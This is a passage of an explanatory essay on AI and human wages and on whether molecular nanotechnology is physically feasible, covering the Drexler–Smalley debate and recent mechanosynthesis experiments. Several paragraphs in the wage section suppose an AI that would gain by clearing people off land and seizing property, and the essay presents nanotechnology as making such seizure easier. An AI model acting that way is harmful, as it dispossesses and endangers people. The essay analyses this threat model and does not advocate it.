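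Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could be a long way off. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion people would take 16 to 23 doublings from that level, though the estimate for computers dates from early 2023 and is now too low. However, a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job, as pocket calculators show. If most jobs take far less computing power than a brain has, wages could hit the ceiling much sooner.

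### Could people be worth more in teams?

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a reason to think that people might be worth more than tests of their individual skills suggest. In its worked example, a coder who works only with other coders earns 1.49, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1. In a firm that also employs writers, the same coder earns 4.13, because each group makes up for the other's weaknesses. Coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing, still earn 2.41 because they help everyone else work together, while anyone who stays out of production gets 0.25.

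These wages are high because a limited number of people have each skill. Imas and colleagues point out that an AI's skills can be copied for the cost of the computing power, which removes this scarcity. If a copy of an AI were as good as a human coordinator, no firm would pay the coordinator more than 1. If the cost of a copy fell below 0.25, the coordinator would do better to stop working. AIs are still poor at coordinating with one another. The paper cites tests in which systems of several AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. That may keep human teams competitive for some time, but probably not against a superintelligence.

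### When wages fall below upkeep

Restrepo argues that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages must end up at least as high as they were before AI. Otherwise, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. But he notes that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them.

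In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They mention materials, space and energy as possible limits, and warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth. But they also expect computing power to grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% between 2015 and 2018. Slower growth would give people more time, but these figures reflect what human engineers achieved, and a superintelligence might do better.

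A simple example shows how a shared resource can push wages below upkeep. Suppose that electricity is scarce and that both people and machines need it. Humanity's present energy use comes to about 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person per day, so take that as a person's upkeep. The highest wage that an AI would pay is the electricity a machine would need to do the same work, including what it takes to build and maintain the machine. As the machines improve, that amount falls:

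| Highest daily wage (kWh) | Daily upkeep (kWh) | Most the AI could gain per worker (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 540 |
| 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | −48 |

At first a person earns up to ten times what they need to live, and an AI that could set wages would gain by keeping people alive and employed. By the last row, a person's work is worth 12 kWh a day, and keeping that person alive takes 60 kWh. The person still has a comparative advantage in something and could still make a trade that benefits both sides. But an AI that had to supply the upkeep would lose 48 kWh a day on each worker. It would do better spending the 60 kWh on five machines that each do as much work as the person.

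People could live on less than 60 kWh, since a human body uses only about 2.4 kWh a day. But they also need land for food. If solar panels covered all the land humans have transformed, they would produce about 10,500 kWh per person per day, far more than any wage in the table. An AI that was short of land would therefore gain more by clearing people off it than by employing them, even in the first row. Land would matter less if the AI could build as easily in the ocean or in space, or if people crowded onto a small part of the land they use now.

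The same figure would be good news for people who owned that land. They could lease it for solar panels and buy food with a small part of the rent, even if their work had become worthless. Restrepo similarly argues in a footnote that even if scarce land and energy pushed wages down, people's total income from work and property would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". People could live well without jobs as long as the AI respected their property. Comparative advantage gives it no reason to do so, because Ricardo's theorem assumes that property is secure.

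## What is molecular nanotechnology, and does physics allow it?

If trade alone would not protect people's property, it matters a lot how hard it would be for an AI to take that property, and molecular nanotechnology would make taking it much easier. No known law of physics forbids the technology, and living cells prove that molecular machines can build more of themselves. But cells do this in water, with soft, flexible parts, and nobody has shown that machines made of something like diamond could do the same.

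### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

In his 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman asked how small people could make things. He suggested using factories to build smaller factories, until tiny machines were making products with every atom in its intended place. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this into a detailed proposal. His 1981 paper described guiding chemical reactions by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position, and his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide audience.

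The book described hypothetical "assemblers" that could build almost anything without pollution and help people settle the solar system, according to Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler also warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, supplied the engineering calculations and described a factory that could sit on a desk.

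Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield and one of Drexler's most careful critics, summarises the reasoning in *The future of nanotechnology*. Biology builds working machines from unpromising materials such as proteins and fats, and evolution designs them by accident. Engineers have better materials and can plan ahead, so they should be able to build much better machines.

Most of what people now call nanotechnology makes materials and devices with very small features, such as computer chips, medical sensors and filtering membranes. It uses light, etching and chemical reactions that act on huge numbers of molecules at once. In Drexler's proposal, a machine would instead control where each bond forms. He later renamed the idea "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion between the two.

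### How a nanofactory would work

The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically bringing reactive parts together at a chosen position. In one of Drexler's examples, a tool holds a reactive carbon atom by a double bond. An arm pushes the atom into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it attaches without extra energy. The arm then twists the tool 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond. Pulling the tool away breaks the other half and leaves the carbon atom on the workpiece.

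The tool then needs a new atom. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, an account by researchers who hoped to build one, the machine would get its carbon from simple fuels such as natural gas, propane or acetylene. It would also need electricity and cooling, and would probably work in a very good vacuum, since stray molecules would react with the tools. Conveyors would carry the finished parts to larger arms, which would join them into gears, motors and computers.

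The factory would need an enormous number of arms. Drexler expects each one to perform about a million operations a second. If every operation added one atom, an arm could finish a part with a billion atoms in 17 minutes, but it would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. The factory would therefore run vast numbers of small assembly lines side by side and join their products in stages. If each stage combined eight blocks into one twice as wide, 27 stages would turn blocks one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across into an object more than ten centimetres across. Spare assembly lines would keep the factory running when others broke.

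Drexler and his followers mostly want to build with "diamondoid" materials. Chemists use this word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but in this debate it means any stiff, strongly bonded solid resembling diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration counts sapphire as diamondoid, though it contains no carbon.

A nanofactory is different from a swarm of free-roaming replicators. Drexler wrote in 2003 that his factories would contain no living cells and no swarms of "roaming, replicating nanobots". Yudkowsky's best-known scenario involves such a swarm, one that lives on sunlight and the elements in air. Each replicator would have to carry a whole factory inside it, find its own raw materials and keep contaminants out, whereas a nanofactory could rely on purified fuel and a power cable. Evidence that a nanofactory is possible is therefore only weak evidence that such a swarm is possible.

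### Would heat shake the machine apart?

At room temperature, every part of a machine jiggles constantly. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, considers this thermal noise the most serious limit on mechanical work at the scale of molecules. A flexible arm would shake too much to place its cargo accurately, so designers try to make the arm stiff.

The size of the problem follows from a standard result in physics. If the arm behaves like a spring, heat gives it an average energy of ½kT for movement in any one direction, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Stretching a spring of stiffness s by a distance x takes energy ½sx². Setting the two equal gives the typical distance between the tip and its target:

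spread = √(kT ÷ s).

At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond, 0.154 nanometres (nm), is a useful comparison:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Spread (nm) | Share of a carbon–carbon bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 132% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 4% |

With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip usually stays within a small fraction of a bond length of its target. But rare large movements matter in a factory that makes billions of bonds. At any moment, this arm has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being more than half a bond length off target in a given direction. Doubling the stiffness cuts the chance to about 1 in 11 million. Over a billion placements, that reduces the number of misses from roughly 150,000 to fewer than 100, which is why so much of the design work is about stiffness.

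This refutes the claim that heat alone makes atomic positioning impossible, but it doesn't show that a nanofactory would work. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), Jones accepts Drexler's framework for calculating thermal noise but objects that Drexler applied it only to the tip of a positioning arm. Keeping the spread in the tip's position smaller than an atom is clearly necessary for such a machine, but may not be sufficient. Jones asked for simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, in which the mounting shakes as well as the mechanism.

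A soft mounting can greatly increase the spread at the tip. If an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre stands on a base with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, the spread is 0.067 nm, more than three times what it would be on a rigid base. The whole path from the tool through the frame to the workpiece therefore has to be stiff. The molecules also have to react in the right way when they meet, however steady the arm is.

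### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, wrote in Scientific American in 2001 that we would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots. Finney (2001) copied the main passages to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley argued that a bond depends on the exact position of every atom nearby, so a robot adding one atom would have to control all the others too. This would take many arms, which wouldn't fit into a space one nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the arm and not come off.

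Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes build proteins in cells by joining amino acids in the order genetic instructions specify. In July, Drexler wrote in *Toward closure* (2003) that Smalley had apparently withdrawn his claim that building with atom-by-atom control was impossible. The two men then exchanged letters, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published that December.

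*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) answers the fat fingers objection in more detail. Smalley had said that an ordinary reaction involves five to 15 atoms. But many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tool moves the other. The remaining atoms don't need fingers because their bonds hold them in place. If the space around the tool were still too cramped, chemists could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and machines would only have to join them. The ribosome works in much the same way, since it joins amino acids that are already made.

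The sticky fingers problem is real but not fundamental, because an atom can leave the tool if the workpiece binds it more strongly. Suppose the difference is half an electronvolt, about a seventh of the energy of a typical carbon–carbon bond. If the atom had time to settle at room temperature, it would be about 250 million times as likely to be on the workpiece as on the tool. The hard part is finding a suitable tool for every step, including tools that release what they carry quickly enough for a factory.

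### Does precise chemistry need water?

In his reply, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the nanobot would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He said enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant a new kind of enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, since it had "eluded us for centuries".

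Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Molecules in a liquid meet at random, so chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. A nanofactory's arm would control which molecules met and at what angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Other chemical groups built into the tool could do what water does around an enzyme. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different reactants or make something else.

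In his last letter, Smalley compared pushing two molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. He argued that a reaction depends on how all the atoms involved move, and that an arm controls only a few of those motions, so the molecules would react, but usually in the wrong way. He accepted that some reactions might work reliably, but thought they would make "a very, very short list".

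Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse it, in a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Industry already grows diamond from hot gas, and chemists make many compounds in liquids other than water. Even in biology, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in ordinary watery surroundings.

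However, biology supports Drexler's proposal less than he needed. He used ribosomes to show that molecular machines can position reactive molecules, but rejected nearly everything about how ribosomes work. A ribosome repeats one kind of reaction on about 20 kinds of building block, and makes flexible chains that fold up by themselves. It is excellent evidence that a machine can position reactive molecules, but it provides little evidence about whether stiff tools in a vacuum could build an engine out of diamond.

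The important question is therefore how many reliable reactions a machine would need. One that could make anything would need a great many, but one that only had to copy itself might need just a few, as long as they could make all of its parts. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration reported that it had used computers to analyse 65 reaction sequences and nine tools. It said that these could build diamond, carbon nanotubes and all nine tools, and that it had checked for all plausible side reactions. This is the most direct answer to Smalley's challenge, but the reactions were only simulated, and the analysis doesn't cover the arms, motors or control systems that a factory would need.

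### Friction, stickiness and Brownian motion

Jones worries instead that familiar machines make poor models for very small ones. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), a short notice of his article, lists strong surface forces, Brownian motion and low Reynolds numbers as difficulties. Brownian motion is the random movement of small objects as surrounding molecules hit them. A Reynolds number compares an object's tendency to keep moving with the drag of the fluid around it. When the number is very low, as it is for a bacterium in water, an object comes to rest almost as soon as it stops propelling itself.

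Surfaces matter more in small machines because a larger share of the atoms is on the outside. If atoms are 0.2 nm apart, about one in 8 million is on the surface of a cube one centimetre wide, compared with more than one in ten for a cube ten nanometres wide. Forces between surfaces that hardly affect a car engine could therefore make tiny gears stick together or waste a lot of energy as friction.

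Engineers have already met this problem in devices with parts a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Another part of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* admits that a sliding joint like those in ordinary pistons would fail in such a device, but adds that designers of molecular machines have known about sticking since at least 1959 and have modelled parts that should avoid it. That fairly answers the objection that they simply copied large machines, but a model of one bearing cannot show that thousands of moving parts would work together.

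A vacuum would remove some of the difficulties Jones raises, since no water would slow the parts down or knock them about. The parts would still jiggle from their own heat, and their surfaces would still attract one another. Jones prefers to learn from biology, which makes use of the jiggling. In cells, molecules drift to where they are needed, and many proteins work by changing shape as they jiggle. ATP synthase, the rotating protein machine that makes most of the fuel in our cells, is very efficient even though it is soft.

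Jones says that scaling down mechanical engineering will be "very much more difficult" than many of Drexler's followers think, but he doesn't say that Drexler's approach is impossible (interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*). This criticism is more modest than Smalley's and harder to answer, because only a working machine or a much more realistic simulation could refute it.

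### What did the National Research Council conclude?

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture things. In self-assembly, parts come together by themselves, as water molecules do when they form an ice crystal. The study's committee decided to look at Drexler's kind of factory too. The National Research Council published the committee's findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

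The committee found that self-assembly already works for many materials and simple devices, but that errors accumulate in complicated ones. If a product has N parts and each goes wrong with a small probability p, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − p)^N. With an error rate of one in a million, 37% of products with a million parts come out perfect. With ten million parts, about one in 22,000 does. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagines medical robots with millions of parts, so a nanofactory would need to find and correct its errors or make products that tolerate them, both of which cells do.

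The committee said that Drexler's arguments for his proposal used accepted science and that researchers had already used microscopes to carry out some reactions at chosen sites. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. The committee concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also noted that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. A diamond gear, for example, might last for ever once made, but making it could take tools that nobody has.

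The committee compared the proposal to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who described space travel by rocket in 1903 and turned out to be right. It also compared the proposal to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

Advocates took the report as encouragement. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised the report's call for experiments that would supply "ground truth for abstract models". The Nanofactory Collaboration quoted the same recommendation when it appealed for funding. But the committee recommended experiments because the calculations had not convinced it either way, and most researchers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could do.

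### Does "static cling" hold living things together?

Yudkowsky has often argued that nanotechnology could produce something much tougher than life. In a TED talk and elsewhere, he said that weak forces like static cling hold proteins together, and that machines with strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, would be far superior. In 2023, a pseudonymous physicist who simulates crystals for a living objected that this gets the chemistry wrong.

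A protein is a long chain of amino acids, joined by covalent bonds, that folds into a particular shape. Hydrogen bonds, which are attractions between a slightly positive hydrogen atom and a slightly negative atom nearby, hold much of the fold in place. Other forces help too, including the tendency of oily parts to avoid water. Some proteins also have covalent bonds between different parts of the fold.

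At room temperature, the thermal energy kT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole of molecules (6 × 10²³ of them). The weakest contacts between molecules, van der Waals forces, have an energy of about 0.4 to 4 kilojoules per mole, so heat breaks them constantly. A typical hydrogen bond has about 10, or four times kT. A carbon–carbon bond has about 350, or 140 times kT, and almost never breaks from heat alone. A fold can survive only because many weak contacts act together.

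Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams taped together would be no stronger than the tape. This explains well why heat can unfold a protein without breaking the chain, and why a diamond blade cuts skin. But many weak bonds together can be stronger than one strong bond. An organic chemist in the discussion pointed out that if you try to pull a single long strand out of Kevlar or collagen, the strand will snap before it comes loose. Yudkowsky conceded that the bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond, and that bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of faults.

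His conclusion about toughness is therefore reasonable, even though he was wrong to contrast living things with "covalently bonded" machines. A solid block of diamond can withstand heat and force that would ruin any protein. But this does not make diamond a better material for a machine that does chemistry. Many enzymes change shape to fit around the molecules they work on, hold them with weak forces during a reaction, and can then release them, which avoids the sticky fingers problem.

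Some catalysts don't need to be flexible. The same chemist noted that some small, fully covalent molecules do similar jobs to enzymes, though they are usually less active. Weak links also make repairs easier, because a cell can cut up a damaged protein and reuse the amino acids, while a broken diamond part would be much harder to recycle.

### Would better replicators outdo cells?

"Grey goo" is the popular name for a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it. Critics with a background in chemistry have argued that such machines could not outdo bacteria, because any replicator living in the open would face the same constraints as living things and end up with much the same solutions.

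To copy itself, a replicator with a diamond shell would need tools that add carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures. Such tools need very reactive molecules, which would destroy anything resembling an enzyme. They also need a vacuum, but the replicator would have to take in raw materials from air or water, and some gas would leak in with them. Pumping it out would use energy that a bacterium doesn't need. The replicator would also have to open its shell to let the copy out, and nobody knows a gentle way to remove carbon atoms from diamond.

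Other materials also have problems. Tiny metal parts would corrode quickly. A shortage of iron already limits the growth of many algae, so a machine made mostly of iron would grow even more slowly. A replicator that used enzymes to collect energy and make its chemical supplies would also need ribosomes to make the enzymes. It would then be an ordinary cell that also had to build and run stiff arms.

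This case is persuasive against machines that are microscopic, self-contained and free-living all at once, but much weaker against a nanofactory. Electricity or a moving rod can deliver power to a sealed chamber without letting in any gas, and human engineers or an AI's machines could purify the raw materials first. Many of the objections also assume that designers would solve one problem at a time in the most obvious way, but a different overall design might avoid several problems at once. For example, an AI could use altered microbes to gather materials and grow quickly, and use diamond machines only for products that cells can't make, such as very fast computers.

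Critics also say that if diamond machinery were so useful, life would have evolved it in more than three billion years. Yudkowsky answers that evolution can reach a design only through small changes that each help, or at least do little harm. He points out that freely rotating wheels are very useful to bacteria but have evolved only a few times, because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other. An engineer can design both at once. This explains why life might have missed a better design, but it is not evidence that one exists.

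### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

People often argue about whether "nanotechnology is possible" when they have quite different claims in mind. The evidence for these claims varies a lot:

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can make or break one chosen bond | Experiments with microscopes | Established |
| A machine can build a wide range of products atom by atom | Ribosomes, for proteins; calculations, for stiff solids | Established for proteins, plausible for stiff solids |
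| Such a machine can build copies of itself | Cells; partial designs for diamond machines | Established in water, unproven for diamond |
| Such machines would outperform life | Known strength of materials; theory | Likely for some tasks, doubtful for living in the wild |

By 2006, scientists had used the fine tip of a scanning probe microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon and to carry out each step of a simple organic reaction. These are experimental results, so they don't depend on Drexler's theories.

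A general builder is a much bigger step. Freitas and Merkle point out that one working design would prove it possible, while a critic would have to rule out every possible design to prove it impossible. They are right, which is why Smalley was unwise to say "never". But the same is true of many technologies that nobody has built, so the lack of a disproof shouldn't make us confident that a general builder is possible.

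A factory that copies itself must also be able to make all of its own parts, tools and control systems, unless somebody supplies the missing ones. A factory could make thousands of useful products and still be unable to copy itself because it couldn't make one type of motor. Cells meet this requirement, using raw materials from their surroundings. Nobody has produced a complete design for a diamond nanofactory with enough detail for others to check that it does too.

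Whether artificial machines would outperform living things depends on the task. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds, but they can't reproduce or find their own food. Diamond machines would probably survive high temperatures better than cells, and they might compute or manufacture faster. They would be least likely to outperform cells at growing in a pond, which bacteria have evolved to do over billions of years. An AI would need machines that could grow in such places only if it released replicators into the wild. If it only wanted its own industry, it could keep its nanofactories indoors, supply them with clean fuel and let them copy themselves there.

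## How far have experiments in atom-by-atom building come?

By mid-2026, researchers at a Canadian company had reported that they could place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface and join them into chains of four. Drexler's nanofactory would depend on operations of this kind. But the company worked on silicon instead of diamond, at a few degrees above absolute zero, and it placed one pair at a time with tools that each delivered only one pair.

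### From xenon atoms to diamond

In 1990, two IBM physicists used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out the company's initials. An STM holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and maps it atom by atom by measuring the tiny current that leaks across the gap. The tip can also move atoms. Xenon hardly forms chemical bonds, so these atoms merely rested on the metal. Researchers soon broke chemical bonds too, using electrons from the tip to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon. In 2003, a Japanese team removed single silicon atoms from a surface and replaced them using mechanical force alone.

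The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, wanted to go much further. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal told its history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally make a nanofactory. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. But as far as titotal could tell, everything on the group's publication list was theoretical or computational.

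One of its simulations tested a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms by two germanium atoms and pressed them onto diamond. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the foundation and then ripping your hand away, which may pull the brick off too. In the simulation, the carbon came away with the tool four times out of five. In a later paper's more advanced simulations, the carbon stayed on the diamond every time, a result titotal found hard to believe.

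The only experimental group to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised the idea in a 2004 debate. His group started on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months, with only a few blurry images of the surface. Moriarty told titotal that the tips were a large part of the problem. A researcher working on silicon can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage, but one working on diamond has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat surfaces are also much harder to prepare on diamond than on silicon. The group moved to silicon and used a tip to operate a mechanical switch made of a few atoms.

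titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", and guessed that at the current rate nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty added that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure". Researchers mostly slid atoms and molecules across surfaces, and he thought that reliably picking up an atom and putting it down again was much harder.

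This was a fair reading of the published research, but the programme had stopped publishing and continued in private, where it moved to silicon. Brian Wang, an early investor, writes in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that a secretive start-up called Nanofactory was already working on the problem in 2009. It grew into CBN Nano Technologies, part of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which was interested in unforgeable documents. Around 2019, the Canadian government agreed to contribute $40 million. CBN Nano Technologies owns a Canadian patent, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, that lists Freitas and Merkle as inventors, and both men are co-authors of the company's main papers.

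### Turning the microscope around

The company began publishing in 2025. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a note by one of the researchers, announced a preprint about molecules that stand on silicon with a small reactive group pointing outward. In December, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described how to use such molecules as tools.

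An ordinary STM tip makes a poor chemical tool because researchers rarely know which atoms are at its end, and those atoms can change whenever the tip touches something. Barrera and colleagues avoided this by reversing the usual arrangement. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 mm tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C leaves a clean, flat crystal tens of nanometres across at the top. A second piece of silicon sits opposite the probe, with tall, narrow molecules scattered over it. As the probe passes over a molecule, the current between them produces an image of the probe's flat end.

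Each molecule therefore acts as the sharp tip, and chemists know its structure because they made it. The researchers build on the flat end of the probe. If one molecule is used up, they can move the probe to another and keep building at the same spot.

The molecule's body is a cage like the smallest diamondoid, except that a germanium atom replaces one of the carbons. Three legs attach it to the silicon. Its head is a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom, which keeps them from reacting too early.

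In the December experiment, the team removed the cap, lined the molecule up with a single hydrogen atom on the probe and brought the two together without applying a voltage. The hydrogen moved to the molecule in 27 of 28 trials. According to the team's calculations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks this reaction when the two are further apart, but shrinks to nothing as they approach. The reaction therefore needs no heat and works at 4.4 K (about −269 °C).

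### How to place two carbon atoms

Adding atoms matters more than removing them if the aim is to build something. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported in May that they had done so, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They started with a silicon probe whose surface atoms each held a hydrogen atom, which made the surface unreactive. One operation went like this:

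1. They used a capped molecule to take an image of the building site.
2. Pulses of voltage knocked two hydrogen atoms off the site, leaving two silicon atoms that were ready to form bonds. These lay on either side of a trough between two rows of atoms.
3. They moved the molecule away from the site and raised the voltage until the iodine cap came off.
4. They lined up the exposed carbon pair with the middle of the trough and set the voltage to zero.
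5. They moved the probe and the molecule together, drew them apart and took another image. They repeated this, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until the image changed.
6. They moved the probe to a fresh molecule and used it to inspect the result.

The team's simulations suggest that in step 5 the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms, so the carbon pair briefly connects the probe to the molecule. When the probe and molecule move apart, the carbon-germanium bond breaks before the carbon-silicon bond. The carbon pair stays on the probe, tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

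Voltage still prepares the site and removes the cap, and only the transfer is purely mechanical. The December experiment showed that a molecule can also remove hydrogen mechanically, so step 2 may not need voltage pulses.

Repeating the operation with fresh molecules let the team place nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. The researchers also brought a new pair to one that was already in place. The new carbon bonded to the old, which produced a chain of four atoms with both ends attached to the silicon. Nobody had reported this structure before. The most complicated thing they built was two such chains side by side, which took four successful steps:

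| Step | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of building the whole eight-atom pattern without a mistake, which is impressive for a structure that needs four separate reactions at the right places. The last step is the least reliable, probably because the neighbouring chain gets in the way. One wrong structure kept appearing at that stage. Cowie and colleagues suspect that either the new carbon attached to the finished chain or the two chains joined together.

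Of the 24 failures across all four steps, nine happened because the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of leaving its carbon there. Another 11 were odd results that the researchers saw only once and couldn't explain, so they would be difficult to design out.

The researchers infer what they built, because no image shows the carbon atoms and their bonds directly. They compare the images with simulated ones and check how images made with the tool change after it loses its carbon. The evidence is strong for the single pairs, because several independent clues agree. It is a little weaker for the four-carbon chains, because the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks. The team attributes this difference to limited resolution.

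### A tool that removes silicon atoms

In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The molecule left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 tries, or 54%. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The team rarely got more than about five steps in a row to go as intended.

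The hydrogen coating probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 93%, since it leaves the carbon only two places to bond. The two experiments also aimed at different points on the surface, so the coating may not explain all of it. The success of mechanosynthesis depends on how the site is prepared as well as on the tool.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule so that it would always remove silicon. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 tries at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left its carbon behind. The team used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in the shape of an L.

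The tool succeeded in all 163 tries, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%. A tool with that failure rate would have a perfect record over 163 tries about one time in 20. It would complete a 100-step job without error only about one time in six.

The redesign is nonetheless good evidence that chemists can choose what a tool does by changing its structure. It also shows why experiments are still necessary. The team calculated that the original tool's carbon-germanium bond and the new carbon-silicon bond differed in strength by only about half a percent. The calculation was too uncertain to predict which bond would break, so the researchers had to test it.

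### How many steps can go right in a row?

Even a simple part for a molecular machine would need far more than four steps, and errors accumulate quickly. At 93% per step,

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

so 100 steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. To have an even chance, each step would have to succeed 99.3% of the time. For a million steps, the failure rate would have to fall to about one in 1.4 million.

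These figures assume that a single mistake ruins the product. If the builders had to start again after every mistake, they would need about 20,000 operations on average to complete 100 correct steps in a row, but only about 108 plus the repairs if they could detect and undo each mistake. Finding and fixing errors would therefore help much more than raising the success rate by a few percentage points.

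The company can already spot mistakes because it takes an image after every step. It has also made a simple repair, using a second silicon-removing tool to take away a stray silicon atom that the first had left on the surface. A misplaced carbon pair may be harder to remove, especially if it has bonded to its neighbours.

### How long would a gram take?

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, or 2.5 × 10²² pairs. If one tool placed a pair every second, it would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ years, nearly 60,000 times the age of the universe. The arm that Drexler imagined, which adds a million atoms a second, would be 500,000 times faster. Even one pair a second is generous, because the company takes several images for each pair and then has to find a fresh molecule. Automation should help, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that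 Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate single molecules.

If each tool placed one pair of carbon atoms a second, a factory would need 8 × 10¹⁴ tools working together to place a gram of carbon in a year. Spaced 10 nanometres apart, they would fit on a sheet less than 30 centimetres across. The difficulty would be positioning them all accurately, giving each one its own instructions and checking what it had built. At present, the molecules land on the silicon at random, some in the wrong position, and the researchers have to search for ones that are standing upright.

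Each tool molecule also delivers only one pair of carbon atoms, after which the researchers move on to another instead of refilling it. The molecule weighs about 20 times as much as the pair it delivers, so making a gram of carbon structures would use up about 20 grams of tools. Chemists make these tools in flasks by ordinary methods, but a nanofactory would have to reload its tools and, if it were to copy itself, make new ones.

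### Would it work at room temperature, or on diamond?

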